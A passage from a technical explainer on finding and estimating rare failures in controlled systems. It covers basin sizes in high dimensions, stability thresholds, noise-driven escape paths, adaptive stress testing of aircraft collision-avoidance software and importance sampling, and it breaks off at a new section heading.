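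Their software also combines continuation with random sampling, starting some runs at each new setting from the attractors it found at the previous one and others from new random states. Reusing known attractors usually lets it keep following one whose basin has become tiny. In a mechanical system with impacts, it found an attractor with small basins that an earlier analysis had missed.

A tester could apply this to a controller by starting at a setting where failure is common, such as a weak motor, and moving step by step towards normal operation. Runs started on the failure attractor would show whether it still exists at full power, and the tester would use random starts to estimate how much of the box leads to it. At least one random start would still have to land in the attractor's basin at some setting, and each start's chance of doing so is proportional to the basin's size.

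## Why random starts miss small basins in high dimensions

A basin's share of random starts can fall quickly as a system gains state variables, even if the basin stays wide in each one. Suppose a failure basin is a box that spans 32% of the allowed range of every variable. With two variables, the box contains about a tenth of the starts. With 12 variables, the number needed to describe a drone's position, orientation and motion, it contains 0.32¹² of them, or about one in a million.

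A grid search is the baseline for more sophisticated methods. With 10 points along each axis, a system with 12 variables needs 10¹² runs, which would take about 32 years at a thousand runs per second. About one random start in a million would land in the box.

Real basins are rarely boxes, and their shapes are hard to picture in high dimensions. Much of what researchers know about these shapes comes from studying a ring of coupled oscillators.

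### A ring with many attractors

Imagine n identical clocks arranged in a circle, each with a single hand. The hands all turn at the same natural speed, so we can ignore that shared rotation and track only the angles between them. Each clock's angle θ is pulled towards the angles of its two neighbours:

θ̇ᵢ = sin(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ) + sin(θᵢ₋₁ − θᵢ)

This is a Kuramoto model, a standard model of synchronisation. In one attractor, synchrony, all the hands point the same way. In the others, called twisted states, each hand is ahead of the previous one by the same angle, 2πq/n, so the pulls from its two neighbours cancel. The whole number q, called the winding number, counts the full turns the hands make as we go once around the ring. Turning all the hands together gives another version of the same state.

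A twisted state is stable if neighbouring oscillators differ in phase by less than a quarter turn, which means |q| < n/4. A ring of 83 oscillators therefore has 41 attractors, with q from −20 to 20. They are all equilibria with a known formula, so none of them is hidden in Leonov and Kuznetsov's sense. It is harder to work out how often a random start reaches each one.

### The dispute over basin sizes

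In 2006 Wiley, Strogatz and Girvan simulated a ring of 80 oscillators from random starts. They found that a state's basin size falls with q, the number of full turns the phase makes around the ring, like a Gaussian, e^(−kq²) for some constant k.

Delabays, Tyloo and Jacquod (2017), in *The Size of the Sync Basin Revisited*, gave two reasons to doubt this result. First, the winding numbers of random starts also follow a Gaussian, so the result might partly reflect how Wiley and colleagues chose the starts. In Delabays, Tyloo and Jacquod's runs with 83 oscillators, the standard deviation of the winding number was 2.63 at the start and 1.63 at the end, and the correlation between initial and final values was 0.47. Second, no feasible number of runs can cover a space with 80 dimensions, since even 10 points per axis would take 10⁸⁰ runs.

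"The size of the sync basin revisited" measures each basin outwards from its attractor. For a large ring of n oscillators, the nearest point found on the basin boundary of the twisted state with winding number q is at a distance proportional to 1 − 4|q|/n. If the basin is roughly a cube of that size, its volume is proportional to (1 − 4|q|/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−4|q|) as n grows. Simulations that pushed the ring away from each twisted state in 1,000 random directions supported the distance formula. The largest push from which 70% of the runs returned shrank linearly with q, except at small q.

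With 83 oscillators, the basin at q = 6 is nearly five million times smaller than the one at q = 3 according to the cube formula, but about 160 times smaller according to the Gaussian fitted to the random starts.

### Most of a basin lies far from its attractor

Zhang and Strogatz (2021) settled the dispute in favour of the Gaussian in *Basins with Tentacles*. They ran the ring of 83 oscillators from up to 10 million random starts, and the estimates for |q| below 7 had already converged after one million. They didn't need to cover the space, because the sampling error of a basin-stability estimate doesn't depend on the number of variables. But none of the 10 million starts reached a state with |q| above 8, so they missed 24 of the 41 attractors.

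Zhang and Strogatz then looked at why the cubes had failed. They moved away from each twisted state in random directions and recorded the distance at which they first left its basin. They also recorded the distance from each random start to the attractor it eventually reached. The second set of distances was much larger and hardly overlapped the first. Cubes based on the exit distances would together fill only about 10⁻³⁴ of the state space.

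Each basin therefore has a compact core around its attractor and long, thin extensions that contain almost all its volume. Zhang and Strogatz compare this shape to an octopus with a small head and long tentacles. A straight line from the attractor leaves the basin, passes through others and often re-enters the first one farther out. The local measurements missed these outer parts because they stopped at the first exit.

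A counting argument suggests that such basins should be common. If every basin fitted inside a box half as wide as the state space in each direction, filling the 83-dimensional space would take at least 2⁸³ basins, or about 10²⁵. The ring has only 41 attractors, so some of its basins must stretch much farther. The argument applies to any system with a bounded state space, as long as the number of attractors grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of variables.

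### Exact sizes for a related ring

*The size of the sync basin resolved* (Groisman, De Vita and colleagues, 2025) explains why the final winding number is approximately Gaussian. The winding number can change only when two neighbouring oscillators point in exactly opposite directions. Once all neighbours are less than a quarter turn apart, they stay that way, so the winding number is fixed. Random starts reach this state in a time proportional to log n, which is too short for distant oscillators to affect one another much. The final winding number is therefore a sum of many nearly independent contributions, which makes it approximately Gaussian.

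Part of that argument rests on simulations. *The Tentacles Landscape* (Groisman, 2026) gives a full proof for a family of models with a different coupling. In the original ring, the pull between neighbours is strongest when they are a quarter turn apart and then weakens, whereas in these models it keeps growing up to half a turn. This prevents neighbours from drifting half a turn apart, so the winding number never changes, and the basin of a twisted state is the set of starts that share its winding number.

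Finding the size of a basin is now a problem in probability. In a random start, the first n − 1 differences between neighbours are independent and evenly spread between minus half a turn and half a turn. The winding number is their sum, measured in turns and rounded to the nearest whole number. Each difference has a variance of 1/12, so for large n the share of starts that reach state q is approximately

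√(6/(πn)) · e^(−6q²/n)

With 200 oscillators, this gives about 0.098 for q = 0 and about 6 × 10⁻⁷ for q = 20. A million random starts would miss the q = 20 state more often than not.

The region close to the attractor gives no hint of this. Groisman proves that the largest ball that fits inside the basin, centred on the attractor, has radius

(π/√2)(1 − 2|q|/n)

This radius is 2.22 for q = 0 and 1.78 for q = 20, so it shrinks by only 20% while the basin's share of starts falls by a factor of about 160,000. In the q = 20 state, neighbouring hands are 36 degrees apart. The shortest way out of the basin is to turn two neighbours by 72 degrees each in opposite directions, which leaves them pointing opposite ways. If we moved all 200 hands by less than 72 degrees each, the ring would still return to the same state.

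A basin can be hard to leave even if random starts almost never land in it. If a failure attractor had a basin like this, random tests would probably miss it, and ordinary disturbances wouldn't push the machine out.

The number of variables makes the basin so rare. In every row of the table, the angle between neighbours is 36 degrees, so the largest ball has a radius of 1.78.

| Oscillators | Winding number | Approximate share of random starts |
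|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 200 | 20 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 400 | 40 | 1 in 400 billion |

Random pushes also make a basin seem harder to leave than it is. With n = 500 oscillators, a push of 2.2 in the worst direction is enough to move the ring out of the basin of synchrony. In a typical random direction, the ring first leaves at a distance of about (π/2)√(n/ln n), or 14, because the push is spread over all the oscillators and no single pair moves far apart. Testing only random directions would overestimate the safety margin by a factor of about six, so testers also search for the worst direction.

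Random starts are even farther away, at a distance of about 41. A straight line from a twisted state with a small winding number to a random start crosses basin boundaries about n/4 times, or 125 times here.

Groisman's results on distances and shapes are proved only for the modified coupling, and whether they hold for the original ring is an open problem. The basin sizes also differ. The standard deviation of the final winding number is about 0.29√n with the modified coupling. For the original ring, Delabays and colleagues' value of 1.63 corresponds to about 0.18√n, and *Cooperative stabilization of persistent currents in superfluid ring networks* (2026) finds the same 0.18√n in simulated superfluid rings. Only about one start in 10¹⁴ would reach q = 20 in the original ring of 200 oscillators, if the distribution is still Gaussian that far from the mean.

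### Stable states that a million starts never reached

Some rarely reached states have basins without long extensions. *Rare but stable* (Tchinda Djeudjo, O'Keeffe and Carletti, 2026) studies swarmalators, which are oscillators that also move. Each has a phase and a position on a ring, and influences all the others. From random starts, researchers had seen only a few outcomes, such as full synchrony, a wave in which phase follows position, and disorder.

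Tchinda Djeudjo and colleagues analyzed the stability of the model's regular patterns mathematically and found families of other stable states. In some, the phase winds several times around the ring of positions, and in others, the swarmalators gather into evenly spaced clusters. A million random starts at each system size reached none of these states. Several of them resemble patterns that researchers had reported as new effects of features added in more complicated models.

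A test of the basins' shape started from each pattern and applied random kicks of increasing size. On the Kuramoto ring, some runs return to the original state even after very large kicks, because the kick can land in a part of the basin that extends far from that state. The swarmalators never returned after a large kick. Patterns with winding number q stop returning once the typical kick to each position and phase exceeds about 0.46/√(q² + 1) radians. This limit is about 12 degrees for q = 2 and less than 3 degrees for q = 10, and it does not depend on the number of swarmalators.

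However, most of these states are neutrally stable rather than attracting, so a small disturbance doesn't grow but may never die away. A winding pattern of 60 swarmalators can be disturbed in 120 directions, and the disturbance dies away in only four of them. After a kick, the system settles into a slightly different pattern, which Tchinda Djeudjo and colleagues count as a return if it is close enough to the original.

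A neutrally stable pattern within a continuous range of similar patterns has a basin of zero volume, so the million random starts would be expected to miss it, as would any larger number. Twisted states on the Kuramoto ring, by contrast, are true attractors that enough random starts would eventually find. Constant noise would also make the system drift from one neutrally stable pattern to the next. Tchinda Djeudjo and colleagues expect that small differences between the swarmalators would turn the patterns into long-lived transients.

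### Measuring a basin from the inside

Random sampling can't measure a basin it never hits, but physicists who study jammed grains have found a way to measure one from the inside. *Turning intractable counting into sampling* (Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to packings of up to 128 soft spheres that repel one another when squeezed together. From any arrangement, the spheres move in directions that lower their energy until they jam. Each jammed packing is an attractor, and its basin contains all the arrangements that end in it.

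A random walker can explore a basin without leaving it. It starts at the attractor, r₀, and proposes small random steps. It moves to a proposed point only if a simulation from that point ends at the attractor, which means the point is in the basin. Otherwise it stays where it is.

To get a volume from this walk, attach the walker to r₀ with an imaginary spring of stiffness k. The spring makes distant points less likely by giving each point r in the basin B a weight. The total weight is

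v(k) = ∫_B exp(−½k|r − r₀|²) dr

With no spring, every weight is 1, so v(0) is the volume of the basin. With a very stiff spring of stiffness K, the walker stays so close to r₀ that it almost never meets the basin boundary. The total weight is then (2π/K)^(d/2), where d is the number of dimensions.

The walker's movements connect the known value to the unknown one. As k increases, ln v(k) falls at a rate equal to half the walker's mean squared distance from r₀, which we can measure at each stiffness. Adding up these changes gives

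ln v(0) = (d/2) ln(2π/K) + ½ ∫₀ᴷ ⟨|r − r₀|²⟩ₖ dk

where the angle brackets mean an average over the walk at stiffness k. This is thermodynamic integration. Dividing v(0) by the volume of the whole state space gives the basin's share of evenly spread starts. In practice, many walkers with different springs run in parallel and sometimes swap positions, because a loosely held walker can get stuck in a thin extension.

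Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *When you can't count, sample!*, tested a refined version on cubes, whose volumes are known. In 500 dimensions the error was below 10%, even though the cube fills only about 10⁻¹⁵⁶ of the smallest ball that contains it. Drawing 10⁸ random points from the ball and counting those that landed in the cube stopped working at about 30 dimensions.

Thermodynamic integration takes a lot of computation because every proposed step needs a full simulation. Martiniani and colleagues needed between 10 and 300 hours per basin. A typical calculation takes around a million steps, and a million random starts would already measure a basin with a share of 10⁻⁴ to within 10%. The method is therefore worth considering only for smaller basins.

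A more basic limitation is that the walker needs a known point in the basin to start from, so the method can measure how rare a known failure is but can't discover an unknown one. A tester would first have to find the attractor another way, such as by continuation or evolutionary search.

### Assigning starts to the wrong basins

Both random sampling and thermodynamic integration rely on simulations that identify the correct end state. Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, found that many studies of jammed packings had probably identified the wrong end states. To save time, researchers often used optimisers, algorithms that find a low-energy state quickly without following the path the spheres would take.

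Suryadevara and colleagues compared two popular optimisers, FIRE and L-BFGS, with an accurate solver on 10,000 random starts for packings of soft disks. The optimisers did well on very small packings, but their accuracy fell exponentially as the number of disks grew. Once packings reached about 64 disks, which have 126 independent coordinates, the optimisers almost never found the right basin. For 128 disks, the team mapped a flat slice of the state space with 640,000 starts, and neither optimiser assigned any of them to the right basin.

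This error is hard to notice because each optimiser still ends at a real jammed packing, but not the one whose basin contains the starting point. The optimisers also made smooth basins look like scattered fragments, which had led some researchers to conclude that the basins were fractal.

FIRE also made the measured basins look too large, probably because its momentum carries the simulation over ridges between basins. Those basins were larger than average, and the total volume is fixed, so smaller basins must have looked too small. A similar shortcut in a controller's simulator could make a rare failure seem even rarer.

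Suryadevara and colleagues list several earlier studies that their findings call into question, including *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction* (Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues, 2016). That paper reported that packings of 32 spheres have basins with a round core and long tails. At the distances where most of a disordered packing's basin lies, the basin filled only about 10⁻³⁰ of the surrounding space. With their accurate solver, Suryadevara and colleagues still found extensions that reach far from the attractor, but these were thicker than the ones the optimisers produced.

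### What carries over to controllers

Kuramoto rings and jammed packings are gradient systems, in which the state always moves downhill in energy, so they can't settle into a cycle. The ring is also highly symmetric, and the Gaussian law relates basin size to the ring's winding number. A robot has motors that add energy, friction that removes it, and feet that hit the ground abruptly. It has no obvious equivalent of a winding number, so we have no reason to expect its basin sizes to follow the same law.

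Driven systems can have complicated basins even with very few variables. The forced pendulum in Wagemakers' catalogue has only an angle and a velocity, yet its basin boundary is fractal. Other parameter settings give it a riddled basin, while enough friction leaves it with a single attractor.

The counting argument doesn't require a gradient system, but it reveals little about the shape of a rare failure's basin. It shows that if a few basins fill a large space, they can't all be compact. If a controller has one goal attractor and one failure attractor, the goal's basin can fill almost all of the space, and the failure basin could be either a compact lump or a tangle of thin extensions.

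As in the flutter model, a controller that recovers from every small push at the goal may still fail from most starts. In Groisman's ring, the gap in size between an attractor's whole basin and the region near the attractor grows with the number of oscillators, and it is already large at 12. About 40% of random starts then end in synchrony, but only about 0.6% have all the phases within a quarter turn of a common direction.

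Casiulis and Martiniani point out that their method for measuring volumes doesn't require an energy function, and they suggest control theory as one possible use. The method only requires checking whether each start ends in the chosen failure, which a simulator can do for a robot as well as for a packing. But a controller that acts in discrete steps can have a basin made of separate pieces. A walker that takes small steps might never leave the piece it started in, and the method would then underestimate how often the controller fails.

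## The smallest push and the most likely path into failure

Random tests measure how often a controller fails, but an optimiser can search for the easiest way to make it fail, such as the worst-direction push in Groisman's oscillator ring. A machine may face one sudden push or a steady stream of small disturbances, and the easiest way out of the good basin can differ between the two.

### One sudden push

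Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths (2015), in *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems*, define the stability threshold as the shortest distance from an attractor to its basin boundary:

d* = min |b − a|, where a is on the attractor and b is on the boundary

No push smaller than d* can knock the system out of the basin. In the scalar loop, d* is 1. For most machines, the tester must choose how to combine different units, such as degrees of tilt and metres per second, into a single measure of push size.

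The algorithm first finds any point on the boundary. It moves outwards from the attractor until a simulation no longer returns, which gives one good start and one bad start. Bisection then tests the midpoint between them and replaces whichever start had the same outcome. In the scalar loop, suppose we begin with 0.5 and 2. The midpoint, 1.25, diverges, so the boundary is between 0.5 and 1.25. The next midpoint, 0.875, converges. After 20 halvings the gap is about 1.4 millionths wide. A system with many variables needs no more halvings, because the search moves along a line. *Subcritical axisymmetric solutions in rotor-stator flow* (2023), a fluid study that uses the same method, puts the limit at about 53 halvings, because ordinary computer numbers then run out of digits.

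Next, the algorithm moves along the boundary towards the attractor. At each step it approximates the boundary with a flat surface, finds the point on that surface closest to the attractor, and moves towards that point. It stops when no nearby part of the boundary is closer to the attractor. The approximation fails if the boundary is fractal. Klinshov and colleagues suggest taking random steps along such a boundary and keeping only those that lead closer to the attractor, but they haven't worked out when this would succeed.

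The algorithm may stop at a point that is closer than its neighbors but not the closest overall. For a pendulum with a constant driving force, Klinshov and colleagues found at least three points where it could stop. The smallest dangerous push was in the direction of the force when the force was weak, but against it when the force was stronger. Basin stability didn't reveal this switch, because random pushes against the force were safer on average at every setting, even where the smallest dangerous push was against the force.

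Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2025), in *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems*, estimate the same distance by random sampling. Their software runs the system from many random starts and reports the distance from the attractor to the nearest start that failed. They used 100,000 starts per setting for systems with two or three variables, and they warn that the computation required is likely to rise drastically in higher dimensions.

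Suppose the boundary is a flat wall one unit from the goal, and we test pushes of 1.1 units in random directions. With two variables, about one push in seven crosses the wall. With 12 variables, only about one in 120,000 does, because the push must point almost straight at the wall. Sampling therefore usually overestimates the smallest push that crosses the boundary.

If the simulator can supply derivatives, an optimiser can choose the direction of the push. Kerswell, Pringle and Willis (2014), in *An optimisation approach for analysing nonlinear stability with transition to turbulence*, fix the size of the push and look for the direction that leaves the system farthest from the attractor after a set time. Each round runs the simulation forwards, then solves a second equation backwards in time to find how the final distance depends on each component of the push. This is the same kind of calculation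 as backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network. The optimiser then adjusts the direction and repeats. Next, the tester increases the size until the final distance suddenly jumps, which means the push has carried the system across the boundary.

Kerswell and colleagues illustrate this with a two-variable system. The attractor is at (0, 0) and the boundary is the line where the second variable equals 1, so the smallest push that crosses it has size 1 and changes only that variable. Very small pushes grow most in a different direction, 48 degrees from the first axis. A push in that direction must have a size of about 1.35 to cross the boundary, so linear analysis would overestimate the safety margin by 35%. Researchers have used the method on fluid simulations with up to a million variables. It would be harder to use on a walking robot, because the derivatives of its dynamics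 can jump whenever a foot hits the ground.

### Following the boundary

Bisection can also trace the boundary. Börner, Mehling and colleagues (2025), in *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation*, did this in a climate model with about 100,000 variables, where a major system of ocean currents can settle into a strong or a weak state. They took one starting point that led to the strong state and one that led to the weak state, then blended all the variables in equal steps to make nine starting points in between. Only the blend closest to the strong state stayed strong, so the boundary was between that blend and the next. Each run simulated 200 years and took about seven hours on one processor, and all nine could run at once.

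After narrowing the gap, they ran one simulation from each side of the boundary until the trajectories separated, then bisected again between the new positions. Repeating this produces a path that stays close to the boundary, although any single trajectory would soon leave it. The path usually approaches an edge state, an unstable pattern of motion that attracts trajectories on the boundary. In the climate model's edge state, the currents strengthened and weakened in a cycle of about 118 years. *Basin Metamorphosis in Coupled Phase Oscillators* (2026) uses the same procedure on a ring of five oscillators, where it ends at unstable equilibria.

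An edge state is often a poor guide to the smallest push. In Kerswell and colleagues' example, the edge state is at (10, 1), about ten times farther from the attractor than the closest point on the boundary.

For a controller, bisection needs a known failure to start from. The tester must also check that the blended states are physically possible, since the midpoint between a standing robot and a fallen one may put a foot through the floor. If the line crosses several boundaries, as it does in the oscillator ring, bisection will find only one of them.

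### A steady stream of small disturbances

Noise can carry a system out of its basin even if no single disturbance comes close to d*. Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell worked out how this happens when the noise is weak. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews their theory for systems of the form

ẋ = f(x) + noise

where f is the motion without noise. Over a short time h, the noise adds a random kick with variance 2εh in each variable, so ε measures its strength. Any path φ(t) has a cost that depends on how far it departs from the undisturbed motion:

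I(φ) = ½ ∫ |φ̇ − f(φ)|² dt

A path that follows f exactly has I = 0. For weak noise, the probability of staying close to a given path is roughly exp(−I/2ε). Let C be the lowest value of I among paths from the attractor to the basin boundary. The average time to escape then grows like exp(C/2ε). If the paths with the lowest I all reach the boundary at one point, almost all escapes happen near that point as the noise becomes weaker.

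The most likely escape path is easy to calculate for gradient systems, which always move downhill on some energy U. It is the path by which the system would return from the boundary, followed in reverse. Its action is twice the energy barrier height ΔU, so the escape time grows like exp(ΔU/ε).

Take the energy U = x⁴/4 − x²/2, which has two wells, at −1 and 1, separated by a barrier at 0. The barrier is 1/4 high. The curvature of U is 2 at the bottom of each well and −1 at the top of the barrier. Kramers' formula uses these numbers to give the mean time to cross from one well to the other:

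mean time ≈ (2π/√2) · exp(1/(4ε))

| Noise strength ε | Approximate mean escape time |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 660 |
| 0.025 | 98,000 |
| 0.0125 | 2,000,000,000 |

The stability threshold is 1 in every row because the boundary doesn't move when the noise changes. On the most likely path, the state moves toward the boundary as fast as it would normally move back, so the noise must supply twice the restoring force in the opposite direction. The noise has to push hardest at x ≈ 0.58, before the state reaches the boundary, because the restoring force is strongest there.

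If a tester runs this system for 1,000 time units, the chance of seeing an escape is about 78% at noise strength ε = 0.05 and about 1% at ε = 0.025. A tester who sees no escape also learns little about how the system behaves under slightly stronger noise. If the real kicks are 10% larger than the simulated ones at ε = 0.025, the mean escape time falls from 98,000 to about 17,000.

One remedy is to test at higher noise levels, where escapes are common, and extrapolate. Between the first two rows, 1/ε increases by 20 and the logarithm of the escape time increases by 5, which gives the correct barrier of 5/20, or 0.25. But this works only if the same escape route dominates at all these noise levels. A different route with a lower barrier could dominate at low noise, and the extrapolation would then overestimate the time to failure.

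Most controlled machines aren't gradient systems, so they have no energy barrier that gives the cost directly. The cost formula still applies, but a computer has to minimise it numerically. *Most probable escape paths in perturbed gradient systems* (2024) shows that the most likely escape path from a non-gradient system can differ from the return path run in reverse. *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* (2015) extends the escape-time formula to such systems.

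*Saddle avoidance of noise-induced transitions in multiscale systems* (2023) finds that when noise is weak but not vanishingly so, and some variables change much faster than others, escape paths can differ greatly from the one Freidlin–Wentzell theory predicts, even while the formula for escape times remains accurate. The theory also assumes bell-curve noise. If a machine occasionally receives very large jolts, a single jolt may be more likely to cause failure than a long run of small ones, and the stability threshold is then more useful.

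### Training an agent to find the most probable failure

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, turn the search for a likely failure into a reinforcement learning problem. A second agent chooses the disturbances, such as gusts of wind or another driver's movements, while the system under test responds as usual. The agent looks for the sequence x₀, x₁, … that maximises

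p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · …

subject to the run ending in failure. Here p(x | s) is the probability density of disturbance x when the simulator is in state s. At each step the agent's reward is log p, so unlikely disturbances cost it more. At the end, it receives a bonus for a failure or a penalty based on how narrowly it missed one. Without the log p term, the agent could simply choose something absurd, like an oncoming car that swerves at the last moment.

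If the disturbances follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the log density of a disturbance x is a constant minus x²/(2s²). Among failing paths of the same length, the most probable is therefore the one with the smallest sum of squared disturbances, x₀² + x₁² + … .

The escape path minimises this too. In the noisy system above, the kick k in one time step is the part of the movement that doesn't come from f, and its variance is 2εh. Adding up k²/(4εh) over the path gives I/(2ε) as the steps become short. Adaptive stress testing therefore searches for the Freidlin–Wentzell path, but needs only a simulator. Comparing paths of different lengths is less straightforward, because each extra step adds a constant that depends on the units of the disturbance.

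Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They received it as compiled software with a hidden internal state, so their agent chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator and could return to any earlier point by replaying them. The agent used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations and spends more time on the promising ones.

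The first experiment used 100 encounters between two aircraft. The starting positions came from a model based on radar data and were chosen to make a near collision likely. The agent controlled how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction. It had 2,000 attempts per encounter, each lasting up to 50 one-second steps. A failure meant the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

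The agent found failures in 18 of the 100 encounters. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded, so the aircraft that had been told to climb was now below the other. With three aircraft, the agent found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft were told to climb because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs. The developers already knew about this fault.

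In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary random simulation found no failures in the same computing time. This is good evidence that the search is more efficient, but 18% is not the failure rate of ACAS X, because the starting conditions were unusually dangerous and the agent was designed to cause a collision. Some failures also required manoeuvres that pilots almost never make, so the most probable failure in a simulator can still be implausible in reality.

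The tester can check whether such a path leads into a failure basin of the undisturbed loop by switching the disturbances off partway along it. If the system recovers when they stop early but fails when they stop later, it crossed a basin boundary between those two times, and bisecting on the stopping time will locate the crossing. This gives the tester an initial state inside a failure basin that random sampling might never have hit.

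### Comparing two versions

Differential adaptive stress testing looks for disturbances that make one system fail while another survives. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace, in parallel simulations with the same random seeds. The agent's reward increased when ACAS X came closer to failure and decreased when TCAS did.

They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each, 27,000 in all. In 28 of these paths, ACAS X had a near collision and TCAS didn't. When they swapped the two systems' roles in the search, they found 39 paths in which only TCAS had one. They consider this reassuring because it agrees with large random simulations, in which ACAS X was safer. But several paths can come from one encounter, so comparing the number of encounters is fairer. The 28 ACAS X paths came from 10 encounters, and the 39 TCAS paths came from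 22. None of these counts measures how often such failures would occur in flight.

The individual cases are probably more useful than the totals. ACAS X waits longer before alerting pilots, which reduces unnecessary alarms but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Comparing a controller before and after retraining in the same way could show whether retraining has introduced new failures.

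### Searches on learned controllers

*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) applied bisection to a learned controller for the J-turn, in which a car spins 180 degrees while reversing and then drives off forwards. The controller's reported success rate was 90.11%. The paper simulated all 1,152 combinations of six test settings, including the weather, how long the car waited before starting, and the speed and angle at which the controller moved to the next phase. To succeed, the car had to turn to within 10 degrees of the target and stop sliding, which it did in 195 cases, or 16.9%.

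That drop is partly due to changes in the controller, since the speed and angle thresholds are part of its schedule. Six of the 12 threshold combinations did not work under any conditions.

Because Chandra Shekar and colleagues already had all the results, they could check which successes a search with fewer trials would have missed. The search tested the extreme settings first, bisected wherever two results differed, and then explored around each success. In 631 trials it found 181 of the 195 successes, missing 14 in two small, isolated pockets. Success was the rare outcome for this controller, but a search for rare failures in a reliable controller could also miss isolated pockets.

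Adaptive stress testing has also spread beyond aircraft. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ship systems whose internal workings the tester can't see. The adversary that made Shi and colleagues' walking robot fall was similar, but its pushes were limited by size rather than probability.

### Local optima, missed paths and missing probabilities

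An optimiser can get stuck on a failure that no small change improves, even when an easier one exists elsewhere. It can also find no failure. When Lee and colleagues' agent found no near collision, they couldn't tell whether the encounter was safe or the search had missed one.

Restarting from different points helps. Klinshov and colleagues estimate how much, for restarts that begin at random points a distance e beyond the smallest threshold found so far. If M restarts all lead back to the same point, the chance of having missed a threshold that is smaller by δ shrinks roughly like

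(1 + δ/e)^(−M(N−1)/2)

where N is the number of variables. With 12 variables and δ equal to e, each restart makes a miss about 45 times less likely. This is too optimistic for a narrow failure basin, because the estimate assumes that the boundary has a similar shape near both points. A thin spike that reaches close to the attractor would catch far fewer restarts. Each restart must also begin outside the basin, and in the flat-wall example with 12 variables, finding such a point 0.1 units beyond the wall took about 120,000 tries.

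Even the true optimum may account for only a small share of failures. Suppose the easiest escape route has a barrier of 0.25, and 100 other routes have barriers of 0.30 but are otherwise similar. With ε = 0.05, the other routes together cause about 37 times as many escapes as the easiest one. The easiest route dominates only when the noise is much weaker.

A tester can find more routes to failure by rewarding the agent for failures that differ from those already found. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* recommends spreading tests evenly over the possible inputs when the hardest tasks reveal no failures. Its method first tests the inputs likely to cause failures and then spreads out, using the locations of any failures it finds.

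The search also doesn't give a probability of failure. Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one near collision, but that is the density of one exact sequence of manoeuvres, and it would change if they measured the manoeuvres in different units. The path is still a good starting point for an estimate, because it shows which disturbances to simulate more often. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) combines searching for failures with estimating their probability. It trains a neural network to predict the probability of failure from each start, uses the predictions to choose the next test, and adds importance sampling when test data are scarce.

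## Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Once a search has found a way for the controller to fail, importance sampling can estimate how likely failure is. It samples dangerous starting states or disturbances more often than they occur naturally, then corrects the estimate for this oversampling.

### Importance sampling

Let ρ(x) be the density of the reference distribution, where x is a starting state or a whole sequence of disturbances. The tester draws x from a different distribution, the proposal, with density q(x). From N runs, the estimated failure probability is

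p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) 1_F(xᵢ), where w(x) = ρ(x)/q(x)

and 1_F(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. If the proposal draws a certain failure 50 times as often as it would occur naturally, the weight w counts it as a fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can draw every failure that the reference distribution can.

In the scalar loop, about 0.1% of starts spread evenly between −1.001 and 1.001 fail, so 1,000 direct runs produce about one failure. Suppose instead that half the runs start anywhere in this range and the other half start in the two outer bands, more than 0.99 from zero. Starts in the bands are then 46 times as common as before, so each has a weight of 1/46 in the estimate. About 46 of the 1,000 runs fail, and the relative error falls from about 100% to 14%.

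Drawing half the runs from the reference distribution also means that no weight can exceed 2. More generally, if a share α of the runs comes from the targeted region and the rest from the reference distribution, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use this cap to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability. They begin with a set of starts that a simplified model predicts to be safe, use a more realistic simulator to learn where the failures are, and sample that region more heavily. With 95% confidence,

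p ≤ p̂ + √(2s² ln 40 / N) + 7W ln 40 / (3(N − 1))

where s² is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. They tested this on a car that must brake behind another. The set of safe starts assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car managed only 3. The gap between the bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly like 1/N, compared with 1/√N for direct sampling.

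The last term of the bound remains even if no run fails. With W = 2 it is about 17/N, so showing that p is below 10⁻⁶ takes at least 17 million runs, whereas direct sampling needs three million runs without a failure. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a failure region that the tester has found, but not the number needed to rule out others.

### Why long episodes break the weights

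If a disturbance arrives at every step, the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps, and the variation builds up. Suppose the disturbances follow a bell curve and the proposal shifts each one by 0.22 standard deviations, in a direction that has no effect on whether the run fails. Each step then multiplies the second moment of the weights (the average of w²) by 1.05. Over 200 steps,

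1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,000

The variance of the estimate rises by the same factor, so the tester would need 17,000 times as many runs as direct sampling for the same accuracy.

This is called weight degeneracy. The average weight is still 1, but half the runs have weights below 0.01, and the heaviest runs, about one in 1,100, together carry half the total weight. A sample that misses those few runs gives an estimate that is far too low.

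The same shift would do no harm if it pushed the machine towards failure, because the failing runs would then have small weights of similar size. The proposal therefore has to shift the random numbers only in directions that make failure more likely. Those directions are difficult to find when each run involves 1,200 random numbers, as in one F-16 simulation described below.

### The ideal proposal contains the answer

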